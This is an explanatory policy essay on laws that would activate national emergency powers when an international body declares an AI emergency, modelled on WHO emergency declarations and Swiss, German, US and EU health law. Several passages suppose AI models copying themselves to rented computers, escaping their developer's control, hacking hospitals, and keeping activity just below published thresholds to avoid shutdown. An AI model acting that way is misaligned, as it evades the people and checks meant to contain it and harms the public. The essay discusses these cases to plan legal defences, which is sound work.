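# National emergency powers that activate on an international AI emergency declaration

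## What an activation law is, and where things stand

An activation law is a law that a national legislature passes in advance to start specified powers or duties when an international body makes a specified declaration. Some national laws already respond this way, loosely or tightly, to international decisions on epidemics, sanctions, oil supply and drug control. For artificial intelligence (AI), a state could prepare reporting duties, limits on access to AI models or a pause on large-scale computing that would start when an international body declares an AI emergency.

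Suppose an international AI emergency declaration comes late on a Friday night. Copies of a powerful AI model are running on rented computers in several countries and breaking into other systems, and the company that built the model cannot switch them off. In one country, the ministry's lawyers spend the weekend reading statutes. The export rules cover sales abroad, the telecoms act covers networks, and the electricity act lets a minister cut supply only when the grid itself is in danger. On Monday the government decides it needs a new law, parliament starts debating one on Wednesday, and the firms hosting the copies receive their first binding order eight days after the declaration. The country next door passed an activation law two years earlier. There, from midnight on Friday, every large computing company must report what it is running, and an official who already has the authority, the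 telephone numbers and a draft order starts to use them.

No country yet has an activation law, and governments may be unable to act quickly without one. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) finds that under current law, neither federal nor state officials in the United States could swiftly cut the electricity to an AI system they believed had escaped its deployer's control. In Britain, a September 2025 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, concluded that the government lacks the powers to intervene in an AI crisis, as Whittaker summarises in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. Governments do sometimes find a power in an old statute. In June 2026, the United States made Anthropic suspend access to two models through what the company described as an export controls directive, which Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic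 "Export Controls Directive"* examines.

### The parts of the law

The *declaring body* is the international organisation, official or group of states entitled to declare the emergency. The *link clause* is the provision of the activation law that gives the declaration legal effect in national law. It might read, "When the Council declares an AI emergency under Article 9 of its statute, Parts 2 and 3 of this Act take effect six hours later and lapse after thirty days." Drafters could instead choose another body, a longer delay or a shorter duration for the measures, or require a national decision (a *confirmation*) before anything takes effect.

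A *triggered measure* is whatever the law brings into force once it activates. It can be a duty, which binds a company from the moment it begins, such as a duty to report large computing jobs, or a power, which an official may use or leave alone. The difference matters because a minister who is only given a power may still hesitate to use it. The measures that come up most often for AI are reporting, the *access restriction* (an order that limits who may use a given model, or withdraws it from use) and the *compute pause* (a temporary legal ban on using large amounts of computing for specified AI work).

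### Declaring, empowering and executing

An emergency declaration is a public, official judgment that an emergency exists, and it usually does nothing by itself. In January 2020, the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). Countries responded very differently. Sweden relied on voluntary measures and personal responsibility, while China imposed mandatory quarantines and restricted movement, as Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) recount in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*. The WHO's declaration gave no minister the power to close a school. Any powers ministers had came from their own countries' law.

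Declaring an emergency and gaining legal power are separate acts, though some legal systems combine them. Under the American National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president has broad discretion to declare a national emergency, and the declaration unlocks standby powers in 137 statutory provisions, according to *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025). Combining the two acts in this way is perhaps why they are easily confused. Under an activation law, an international body makes the declaration, and the national legislature has decided long before which powers will follow.

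Somebody also has to carry the measure out. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) suggests imagining that an unreleased frontier model copies itself to rented cloud computers, then asking who would detect it if it happened today, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency should consult and what legal powers it would need. Legal power is only one of these four items. The paper also reports a small pilot that rated 13 government capabilities against a library of crisis scenarios. Some of the scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI system required 12 of the 13 at once, so a single gap would make the response fail. Each capability had at most two ratings, and the full list has 65 capabilities, so the number is best read as an illustration. Still, it seems right that even a perfect statute achieves little if nobody can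 find the right data centre.

Existing AI laws show the same gap. California, New York and the European Union have all passed laws that require companies to report AI incidents. The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, notes that "reporting is not response", and Mengesha and colleagues observe that these laws presume a recipient who can contain and repair what the companies report.

The delay between the start of a crisis and the moment a measure takes effect has several parts: noticing the problem, agreeing to declare an emergency, obtaining legal power, and acting on it. An activation law removes only the delay in obtaining power, which made up most of the eight days in the Friday-night case. If the declaring body had needed three weeks to agree that anything was wrong, the country with the law would still have been eight days ahead of its neighbour, but both would have been very late.

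### What the measures act on

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its developer *trains* it by running enormous quantities of text, images, code and practice problems through a network of adjustable numbers, and repeatedly making small changes to those numbers to improve the outputs. Training the largest models takes many thousands of specialised chips and lasts weeks or months. The final numbers are the model's *weights*, and for practical purposes they are the model.

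Engineers call the everyday use of a trained model *inference*, or serving. The weights stay fixed, a request goes in, and an answer or an action comes out. Serving a model takes far less computing than training it. Colgan and colleagues conclude that a dangerous system could run in many more places than the few where a developer could have trained it, and that those places are smaller and harder to spot. A compute pause aimed at training can focus on a short list of very large installations, but it doesn't affect models that already exist. For those, a government needs an access restriction or a way to shut down the machines that serve them.

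Weights are also easy to copy. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model without asking the developer, and some developers publish their weights so that people can do this. Ordering a developer to withdraw a model therefore works well when the developer holds the only copy, but hardly works once the file is on the internet.

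The chips sit in *data centres*, large buildings with heavy electrical supply and cooling. *Cloud providers*, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent out the machines inside. Some data centres house equipment belonging to many firms, an arrangement called *colocation*. So one company may train a model, another offer it to customers, a third rent out the chips and a fourth run the building. Colgan and colleagues describe an invented but realistic case in which a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier developer's weights, trains the model further for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation centre. The resulting agent begins hacking into hospitals and utilities. The original developer has no operational control over the agent, so an order addressed to the developer would achieve nothing.

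For that reason, the same researchers set out who can act at each stage of an escalating response. The developer and the deployer watch for trouble. The developer or the cloud provider can disconnect the system from the network and cancel its credentials, and the developer can shut down the copies it controls. After that, the data centre operator can close the facility, and then network companies and electricity utilities can step in. An activation law that covers only "AI companies" will miss several of these actors.

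### The position in December 2026

No international body has the authority to declare an AI emergency. The United Nations has created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but Wilkinson and colleagues judged in March 2026 that no international institution yet looked well suited to handling a global AI crisis. There is also no shared test for declaring an emergency. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found no operational criteria for deciding when an incident should pass from national handling to international coordination, and drafted eight. English-language searches found no national law that activates on an international AI emergency declaration, though one may exist in another language. Legislators and governments are instead proposing national emergency powers with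 national triggers. *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes an American bill of this kind. British peers requested a shutdown power, as Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. The British government later proposed its own clause, which would reach AI companies anywhere in the world, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). China has instead drawn up national guidance on emergency response for generative AI services, and *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) dates its first draft to December 2024.

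The parts of an activation law have been proposed, but separately. On the national side, Wilkinson and colleagues come closest. They recommend domestic contingency powers that would be "automatically activated" under pre-defined conditions, though they do not make an international declaration the condition. These powers would let a government demand data quickly, impose temporary operational restrictions and open international channels, subject to judicial limits and strict transparency. On the international side, the legal scholar Jon Truby wants a UN-backed framework with warning signs, crisis triggers and shutdown measures agreed beforehand, according to a summary of his article by the Centre for International Law, NUS, *Jon Truby's TIME Op-Ed Argues for a Global Legal and Diplomatic Plan*. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the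 Well-being of Humanity* (2025) proposes joint interventions, such as halting deployment or suspending experiments, on the model of the World Health Organization's emergency committee. The general idea is familiar enough that *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, counts "stabilization and emergency response" among seven models for a new international organisation. These proposals leave open the link clause, the provision that would give an international decision legal force within a country.

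### Arguments on each side

The obvious attraction of an activation law is speed. Goitein gives the standard reason for granting emergency powers, that a deliberative body with two chambers cannot always respond quickly enough. Computer incidents develop quickly. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, the WannaCry ransomware of May 2017 infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day. A common trigger would also let states act together. The British government rejected a "kill switch" in September 2026 because blocking a model inside Britain would do little while the same system remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report relayed by Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). An activation law in twenty countries would partly meet that objection. Legislators who write the rules before an emergency also have time to include limits.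 Britain entered the Second World War with a "War Book" of contingency manuals for every department and with emergency legislation designed to be reversible, a precedent that Mason's *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* compares favourably with present practice.

But the country gives up some of its own judgment. Its government would have to answer to voters for shutting down services because of a decision it did not take and may have opposed. That decision may also be wrong. The House of Lords Library notes that experts disagree about when, if ever, AI systems actively escaping control will become a significant risk. The declaring body would have to act despite that disagreement, and a false alarm would disrupt services in every country with a link clause. The disagreement could also prevent the body from declaring anything, leaving a state that had built its defences around the declaration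 still waiting for one. Governments could also abuse the arrangement. One that already wanted to suppress a model or punish a company could use an international declaration as cover, and a state with influence over the declaring body could press for a pause because it would hurt a rival's industry more than its own.

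## Who could declare an international AI emergency, and how

The best working model for an AI emergency declaration comes from public health. The WHO's Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) under the International Health Regulations, which bind 197 states parties. Directors-General did so eight times between 2009 and 2024.

### The PHEIC procedure

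The process normally starts when a state finds something odd on its territory, such as a cluster of unexplained pneumonia. Its health officials then answer four questions annexed to the Regulations: whether the public health impact is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk that it will spread abroad, and whether there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. If the answer to at least two is yes, the state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. Because governments sometimes prefer to keep quiet, the WHO may also pick up reports from other sources and ask the state to verify them. The state must then give a first reply within 24 hours.

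The WHO Director-General checks whether the event meets the legal definition of a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), which is an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The Director-General consults the affected state, but the process continues if the two cannot agree within 48 hours.

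The Director-General then picks experts from a standing roster to form an Emergency Committee. An affected state should have nominated at least one of them. Under the amended rules, which the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces, the affected state may present its views to the committee but may not ask it to postpone the meeting. The committee advises the Director-General, who makes the decision after also considering the state's information, the answers to the four questions, the scientific evidence and the risks to health and to international traffic.

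After declaring a PHEIC, the Director-General must issue temporary recommendations, such as screening departing travellers or quarantining suspected cases. States may ignore this advice. The recommendations expire after three months, but the Director-General can extend them for up to three months at a time. When states renegotiated the Regulations, some wanted to make WHO recommendations binding. A review committee replied that recommendations may work better during a PHEIC if they are not mandatory (PAHO, 2023).

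To end a PHEIC, the Director-General consults the affected states, hears the committee and decides whether the event still meets the definition. An affected state can propose ending it. If the disease remains a long-term problem, the WHO can switch to standing recommendations. The Regulations set no time limit on these, as ASIL Insights (2024) points out, though the Director-General set end dates for those on COVID-19 and mpox.

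The rule that the affected state cannot veto or delay a declaration would matter even more for AI, because the government that knew most about a runaway model would probably be that of the country whose company had built it.

### COVID-19 and the new top tier

On 31 December 2019 the WHO's office in China noticed a public statement from the Wuhan health authorities about cases of pneumonia. The WHO asked China for verification the next day and received details on 3 January. The Emergency Committee first met on 22 January and, though divided, advised against declaring a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). China announced new containment measures in Wuhan the same day, so the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, called the committee back on 23 January, when China had 557 confirmed cases, according to the WHO. The members were still divided. The WHO's *Statement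 on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020) records that several thought it too early to declare a PHEIC, "given its restrictive and binary nature". The committee offered to meet again in about ten days. Tedros told the press that the outbreak was an emergency in China but not yet an international one (UN News, 2020).

The committee met again a week later, from 13:30 to 18:35 Geneva time on 30 January, according to the WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2020). Tedros declared a PHEIC that evening and ended it on 5 May 2023. The declaration came eight days after the committee first met, and a national law activated by the declaration would not have shortened that delay.

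Many governments did little even then. On 11 March 2020 Tedros described COVID-19 as a "pandemic", a word with no legal meaning in the Regulations, and a WHO review committee later found that most countries substantially stepped up their response only after that. Zhang and Guo (2025), in *To tier or not to tier*, treat this as a main reason why member states added the term "pandemic emergency" to the Regulations in 2024. It means a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that has spread widely, is overwhelming health systems and is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so. It must also require rapid international action involving the whole of government and society. The amendments took effect for most states in September 2025. Eleven states, including the United States, rejected them, seven only because their parliaments had to approve the amendments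 first. A national law that refers to a "pandemic emergency" may therefore rely on a category its own government has not accepted.

States also considered, but dropped, a lower tier called an "early action alert" for events that fall short of a PHEIC. It would have given the divided committee of January 2020 an option its members could agree on. The review committee on COVID-19 had concluded that an intermediate alert would not solve the problem of inaction. Zhang and Guo agree, and add that the WHO already publishes early warnings by other routes. Their argument is persuasive for health, where an alert works only if governments choose to respond, but it is weaker for AI if national law attaches a duty to each tier. For example, a low-tier AI declaration that required computing companies to report what they were running would produce information even if ministers took no action.

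The WHO has declared emergencies both too readily and too late. In 2009 it declared a swine flu emergency and then a pandemic, and critics accused it of overreacting when the virus proved milder than feared. It later separated national actions from its global influenza phases. In 2014 it did not declare an Ebola emergency until August, though Guinea had reported the outbreak in March. Heath (2016), in *Global Emergency Power in the Age of Ebola*, attributes such failures to expert institutions having to make political decisions in a crisis, which can end up looking neither scientifically nor politically justifiable. Among other remedies, he proposes building dissent into the procedure. An AI body would probably find its decisions even harder to justify, since experts disagree more about runaway AI than about viruses.

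### When two bodies can declare

During the 2024 mpox outbreak, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, declared a continental emergency before the WHO declared a global one, as Global Strategy Lab's *Who Has the Power to Declare a Global Health Emergency?* recounts. Africa CDC made its declaration on 13 August, and the WHO followed the next day. When the WHO ended its emergency in September 2025, Africa CDC kept its own in force.

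A second declaring body is useful when the first is slow, or when a crisis threatens one region more than the rest. But with two bodies, a link clause that activates on "an international declaration" would leave companies and courts arguing over which declaration counted and when it ended. The clause has to name one body, or name several and set a rule for when they disagree.

### What would count as an AI emergency

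Truby's *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* gives the most developed definition of an AI emergency, as an extraordinary event that arises from the development, use or malfunction of AI, risks severe harm across borders and exceeds any single country's capacity to cope. The last condition is stricter than the PHEIC test, which requires only that the event may need a coordinated response. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* instead uses the scale of the harm, which must match a major natural disaster in deaths, injuries or lost property. That is a sensible basis for planning, but a body that waited for such losses before declaring an emergency would be too late to prevent them.

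Truby would also include events in which AI is only suspected or is one of several plausible causes. He expects the first signs of an AI emergency to look like an ordinary outage or security failure, and proof may come late or never. He is right that a body that had to prove the cause first would rarely act in time, but his wider definition would also cover many events unrelated to AI. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Few outsiders could have ruled out an AI cause in the first hour. If a declaration had started a compute pause that morning, AI developers would have had to stop work because of a faulty security update.

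One way around this is to let suspicion activate only the milder measures. Reporting duties are a relatively light burden, and the reports would help show whether AI was involved. A compute pause could wait for better evidence. Truby's plan is compatible with this, since he asks governments to agree on a severity scale and on criteria for credible suspicion.

Truby also wants governments to name a global coordinator who can convene them quickly, with help from technical experts, police and disaster specialists. He would place the coordinator within the United Nations, because an AI emergency "will not respect alliances" and because countries without much AI capacity need help too. He doesn't want a new agency, but doesn't say which UN office should take the job. In a second article, summarised by the Centre for International Law at NUS, he calls for a single authorised channel for communication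 and containment if a superintelligent system escapes. A coordinator of this kind could speed up a declaration considerably, but the power to convene governments doesn't include the power to make a decision that changes the law in twenty countries. Someone would still have to be given that power.

### The candidates and their present mandates

The UN Security Council has the strongest legal powers of any candidate. Under the UN Charter it can determine that a situation threatens international peace and order measures that bind every member state. It has interpreted such threats broadly before, as in September 2014, when it called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. The Charter would allow it to make the same finding about an AI system. But the Council has no criteria for an AI emergency, no technical committee to advise it and no deadline for deciding.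 The United States and China, home to most of the leading AI developers, can each veto a resolution.

The UN's two AI institutions have much weaker mandates. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026). The General Assembly asked it to assess the evidence without prescribing policy. In June 2026 the panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026). A general warning, however, is not a finding that a particular emergency has begun. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to talk. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and 111 of the participating countries had never joined any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). That breadth gives it legitimacy,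 but a forum that meets for two days at a time cannot respond to a crisis that begins between meetings.

These mandates may grow. On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The next day he urged the Security Council to use the panel and the dialogue to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). allAfrica lists testing, standards, transparency and support for poorer countries among the framework's elements, but not an emergency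 declaration. Shared standards and incident reports would still supply much of the evidence that a declaring body needs. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to carry the proposal forward.

A group of willing states could move faster. On 9 November 2026, the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*. Two weeks later, French President Emmanuel Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, allAfrica reports. Participants in the Paris talks backed faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*, and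 the signatories promised shutdown mechanisms. The French group CeSIA objects that the text lacks means of enforcement, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

The Paris group currently has no mandate to declare an emergency. Its members have made commitments, but they have not agreed on a voting procedure, a threshold or an official who could speak for them. They could add these by a short agreement among themselves, and each could then pass a link clause that referred to the group's decisions. However, neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories, so a declaration might not bind the companies that mattered most. Companies have also signed alongside governments. They would be valuable sources of information in an emergency, but they shouldn't have a vote on whether their own products have caused one.

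The third candidate is the network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, launched it in San Francisco in November 2024, and its members have since tested models together. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which roughly describes its mandate. The network has no treaty behind it, and its members have not given it the power to declare an emergency. China is not a member. But the network's staff have much of the technical knowledge that diplomats in Paris or New York lack.

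The most practical arrangement would probably divide the work as the WHO does. The institutes, perhaps with members of the UN panel, could serve as the emergency committee, and a small council of states could decide, within a fixed number of hours, whether to declare an emergency. This would not remove the tension Heath describes, but it would make clear who was answerable for the science and who for the politics. It would also build on existing institutions, an approach that Chatham House found worked best in earlier crises.

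### Judgment or measurement

A law could also activate emergency powers when a number passes a threshold, without any body declaring an emergency. The World Bank used this kind of trigger in the $320 million of pandemic bonds it sold in 2017. The bonds paid generous interest, but if an outbreak met set conditions, investors would lose some or all of their money, and the Bank would pass it on to poor countries to fight the disease. For Ebola, the conditions included at least 250 deaths overall and at least 20 in a second country.

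Ebola broke out in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2018 and killed more than 2,200 people before the outbreak ended in June 2020. The death toll passed 250 within five months. But health workers largely stopped the disease at the border, and only a handful of people died in neighbouring Uganda, so the condition of 20 deaths abroad was never met and the bonds paid nothing. A separate cash fund in the same scheme did pay about $61 million. The bonds later paid out for COVID-19, but not until April 2020, eleven weeks after the WHO had declared a PHEIC, because the rules also required a twelve-week wait from the start of the outbreak.

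The formula worked as written, but it never triggered. Its designers had chosen to measure cross-border deaths, and this outbreak, though terrible, caused few of them. Human judgment worked only moderately better. The WHO's Emergency Committee advised three times against declaring a PHEIC before the Director-General declared one in July 2019, almost a year into the outbreak.

Measured triggers still have advantages. Companies can see in advance what will activate the law, and governments cannot change a measurement by lobbying. Vague legal tests can also be hard to apply quickly. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* gives the example of deciding whether an incident has infringed European obligations that protect fundamental rights, and suggests defining measurable substitutes beforehand. These might be the number of unauthorised copies of a model running on outside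 machines, or the number of hospitals that lose their computer systems in a day.

But somebody must collect those numbers, and the companies under suspicion hold much of the data. A capable system trying to avoid shutdown might also keep its activity just below a published threshold, whereas a virus can't adapt to the terms of a bond. Measurement therefore seems best suited to starting the process. Crossing a threshold could require the declaring body to meet within twelve hours, or automatically activate reporting duties, while the body kept the power to declare emergencies that the thresholds didn't cover.

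### What the declaration must contain

A PHEIC declaration can be loosely worded because most of what follows from it is advice, but a declaration that activates legal duties has to be specific enough for a company's lawyers to know what the company must do and when. A usable text might read: "Tier 2 AI emergency. Covers Model X, all copies of it and all models trained from its weights. Begins at 00:00 UTC on 12 March. Expires at 00:00 UTC on 11 April unless renewed."

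The description of the systems covered needs the most care. A product name is too narrow, since anyone who holds the weights can run them under another name. A digital fingerprint of the file identifies only exact copies, because even a little further training changes it, so the sample text also covers models derived from the original. If the declaring body does not know in the first hours which model is responsible, it could describe a class of systems, such as AI agents running on more than a stated number of chips, and choose a tier that activates only reporting.

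The severity tier lets each country decide in advance which emergency powers a declaration will activate. One legislature might attach reporting duties to Tier 1 and access restrictions to Tier 2, while another might respond only to Tier 3. This works only if the declaration states the tier explicitly. If national officials had to infer it, they would be remaking a decision that was meant to be settled in advance.

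The start time should be a single moment in universal time, so that a firm with data centres on three continents doesn't face three different deadlines. Companies also need a way to check that the declaration is genuine, because a forged one that paused a country's computing could be an effective attack. Truby worries about false messages in an AI crisis and recommends authenticated channels, including analogue ones such as radio.

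A public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) has no expiry date. Temporary recommendations expire after three months, but the emergency continues until the Director-General of the World Health Organization ends it. The COVID-19 emergency lasted more than three years, and the one for polio, declared in May 2014, was still in force eleven years later. A compute pause tied to a similarly open-ended declaration could outlast the model it was meant to stop. If an AI emergency declaration lapses after thirty days, the declaring body has to meet again and give reasons for renewing it.

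## Health laws that refer to World Health Organization declarations

Most national laws do not refer to the WHO's declarations of a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). *A legal mapping of 48 WHO member states' inclusion of public health* (2024), a review published in the *Lancet*, searched legislation through government websites, external reviews of countries' preparedness and several legal databases. It found references to the PHEIC in 16% of countries, or about eight, and to a pandemic in 37.5%. The abstract in one place gives the sample as 28 states, but 48 is almost certainly right, because 37.5% of 28 is not a whole number.

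Even this small count probably overstates the number of link clauses. A statute can mention a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) in a definition that no other provision relies on, and a statute that uses the word "pandemic" may let a national minister decide when one has begun. The percentages don't show what the laws do, so some of the clauses are worth reading.

### The Swiss clause

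The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Federal Act on Controlling Communicable Human Diseases* (2012), usually called the Epidemics Act, distinguishes normal, special and extraordinary situations. Under Article 6, a special situation can arise in two ways. The first is domestic and requires that the ordinary authorities, mainly the cantons, cannot control the disease, and that there is also a high risk of infection, a special risk to public health, or serious consequences for the economy or other areas of life. The second is a link clause, which requires that the WHO has announced a PHEIC that "poses a risk to public health in Switzerland".

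The WHO route does not require the cantons to have failed, so a PHEIC lets the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, step in while the cantons are still coping.

In a special situation, the Federal Council may order four kinds of measures after consulting the cantons. It can impose measures on individuals, such as quarantine, and on the population, such as closing schools. It can also require doctors to help fight the disease, and make vaccination compulsory for certain groups. The cantons already hold most of these powers in normal times, so the main effect of a special situation is to let the national government give orders that would otherwise have to come from 26 cantonal governments. An AI activation law in a federal state could be useful for the same reason, even if it created few new powers.

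*Dreistufiges Lagenmodell wird präzisiert* (2023), a fact sheet from the Federal Office of Public Health (BAG) on a planned revision of the Act, states that a PHEIC does not automatically create a special situation, even though Article 6 says that one "arises" when the conditions hold. The Federal Council decides after judging the danger within Switzerland. This reading is sensible, since somebody has to judge whether a foreign outbreak threatens the country, and Article 6 names nobody else who could.

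Article 12 comes closer to creating an automatic duty. It requires doctors, hospitals and laboratories to report observations about several classes of disease, including those that states have agreed internationally to monitor. An international agreement can therefore add to what a Swiss laboratory must report, although the Federal Council still specifies which observations must be reported and sets the deadlines.

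### The German clause

Under section 5 of the Infection Protection Act (*Gesetz zur Verhütung und Bekämpfung von Infektionskrankheiten beim Menschen*, 2000), Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, decides whether there is an "epidemic situation of national significance". It may find one only if public health is in serious danger throughout the country, either because the WHO has declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) and a dangerous communicable disease threatens to enter Germany, or because such a disease is spreading or threatens to spread dynamically across several German states.

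The WHO ground lets the Bundestag act before the disease has reached Germany but does not require it to. The limits on a finding are stricter than the conditions for making one. The Bundestag must lift the finding when the conditions no longer hold, and the finding lapses after three months unless the Bundestag renews it.

As the Act stood in July 2023, a finding allowed the health ministry to issue certain regulations without the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states. Most of these regulations concerned medical supplies. The ministry could suspend parts of medicines law, buy and distribute products, forbid their sale, and order factories to open, close or change what they made. The Act also provided for compensation when the ministry closed or converted a factory. Anyone drafting a compute pause would have to settle the question of compensation for data centres.

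### American and European rules

The United States refers to the WHO in its definition of "public health emergency" in 42 CFR 70.1, part of the quarantine rules that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) revised in January 2017. A disease event qualifies if it meets any one of five conditions. Two depend on American officials. The CDC's director may determine that the disease could spread widely or is very likely to cause death or serious illness, or the health secretary may declare an emergency. The other three depend on the WHO's procedure. An event qualifies if someone has notified the WHO of it as a possible public health emergency of international concern, if the Director-General has declared it to be one, or if the Director-General has issued temporary or standing recommendations about it.

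No American official has to confirm the WHO's decision before the American definition of a public health emergency applies, so this clause is more automatic than the Swiss or German one. But the definition has little effect. Federal officers may detain a traveller whom they reasonably believe to be infectious with a disease on the national quarantine list. If the traveller is infected but not yet infectious, they may do so only if the disease would be likely to cause a public health emergency if it spread. A WHO declaration can therefore widen the group of people whom officers may detain, but it does not require them to detain anyone. On 31 January 2020, the day after the COVID-19 declaration, the CDC quarantined 195 people evacuated from Wuhan. It could have relied on its own director's judgment to justify this, without mentioning the WHO. The definition also did not depend on American membership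 of the WHO, so the country's withdrawal in January 2026 did not by itself remove the WHO conditions.

The European Union used WHO recognition to relax its requirements for medicines. Regulation 507/2006 allowed the Commission to authorise some medicines before their makers had complete clinical data, provided the makers supplied the rest later. Eligible medicines included those for emergencies that either the WHO or the Union had "duly recognised", and for these the Commission could also accept incomplete laboratory and manufacturing data. Regulation 1234/2008 contained a similar rule for changes to flu vaccines during a recognised pandemic, which the Commission extended to coronavirus vaccines in 2021. In both cases, recognition made a company eligible for the easier route, but regulators still had to assess the product and decide whether to approve it.

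In case the WHO was slow to act, a 2013 EU decision on cross-border health threats allowed the European Commission to recognise an emergency before the WHO had declared one. Since 2022 the Commission has been able to do so whether or not the WHO has acted, though it must liaise with the WHO first. In 2023 it proposed a temporary emergency authorisation for medicines that would depend only on the EU's own recognition of an emergency. The EU seems to be moving from relying on an outside body towards making its own declarations.

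None of these clauses imposes a new duty on anyone when the WHO declares an emergency. The American and European rules automatically change a legal category, which gives officials somewhat more room to act. In Switzerland and Germany, the declaration gives the government or parliament a ground for acting, but they decide whether to act. Contracts have gone further than these statutes, and the WHO's declaration of a flu pandemic in 2009 bound several European governments to buy vaccine. An AI law that started reporting duties as soon as an international emergency was declared, with no national decision, would be more automatic than any of these four sets of rules.

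A clause's wording also affects whether it still works after the international system changes. Because every "pandemic emergency" is also a PHEIC, the Swiss and German clauses cover the new tier without amendment. The rule for flu vaccines refers to a recognised "pandemic situation", which matches neither term exactly. An AI activation law could avoid this problem by referring to a declaration "at Tier 1 or above", which would also cover any higher tier added later.

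### From the declaration to the first measures in 2020

Swiss law already linked emergency powers to WHO declarations when the WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency on 30 January 2020. Switzerland confirmed its first case on 25 February. On 28 February, 29 days after the WHO's declaration, the Federal Council declared a special situation and banned events of more than 1,000 people.

*Prüfung des Eskalationsmodells (Art. 6 und 7 EpG)* (Althaus, Schlaufer and colleagues, 2022), a study for the Swiss health office, reconstructs the weeks before the Federal Council declared a special situation over Covid-19 on 28 February 2020. By the end of January, three studies had estimated that each infected person would infect between 2.2 and 2.7 others. The first detailed estimates of how many infected people would die appeared on 10 and 14 February, and the WHO included them in its situation report of 19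 February. The study concludes that the legal conditions for a special situation were met by that day at the latest. On 24 February, a section co-head at the health office asked for the Federal Council to declare a special situation the same day, but her colleagues noted the request and took no action. Scientists from several universities wrote to the government the next day, three days before the declaration.

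On this account, the danger took about 20 days to become clear enough, and the government took another nine to act. Althaus was one of the scientists who wrote to the government, so he isn't a neutral judge of how quickly it should have listened. But the date of the ignored request doesn't depend on his judgment, and it shows that at least four days passed after the office's own specialist called for action.

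It is unclear whether the link clause influenced the decision. The ordinance of 28 February cited the paragraph of Article 6 that lists the measures, not the one that sets out the two routes. The internal request relied on a special danger to public health, wording from the domestic route. The government could have used either route, since COVID-19 was a PHEIC and plainly threatened Switzerland by then. At most, the evidence shows that the clause was available for 29 days and didn't make the government act sooner.

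An automatic clause would have given the Federal Council its powers on 30 January, but the events of that autumn suggest that it might not have used them. The government moved to an extraordinary situation on 16 March, and Althaus and colleagues credit this with letting it respond quickly without consulting the cantons. On 19 June it returned to the special situation. When infections rose in October, the Federal Council had held the necessary powers for months, but according to Althaus and colleagues, a dispute with the cantons over who should act considerably delayed new measures, especially limits on large events. In November and December, Switzerland had the highest excess mortality in western Europe, though other factors also contributed to those deaths. This is an argument for attaching at least some duties directly to an AI emergency declaration, so that they don't depend on two levels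 of government agreeing.

Germany's first national emergency law, the Act of 27 March 2020, came 57 days after the WHO's declaration. It created the "epidemic situation of national significance", and the Bundestag made its first finding of one while passing the Act. A WHO declaration was not yet a ground for such a finding. The governing parties' bill of 3 November 2020, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Dritten Gesetzes zum Schutz der Bevölkerung bei einer epidemischen Lage* (2020), did not include that ground either, but parliament added it before passing the law that month. The 57 days therefore measure how long Germany took to write a new statute while the virus spread. German states had already closed schools in mid-March under existing powers.

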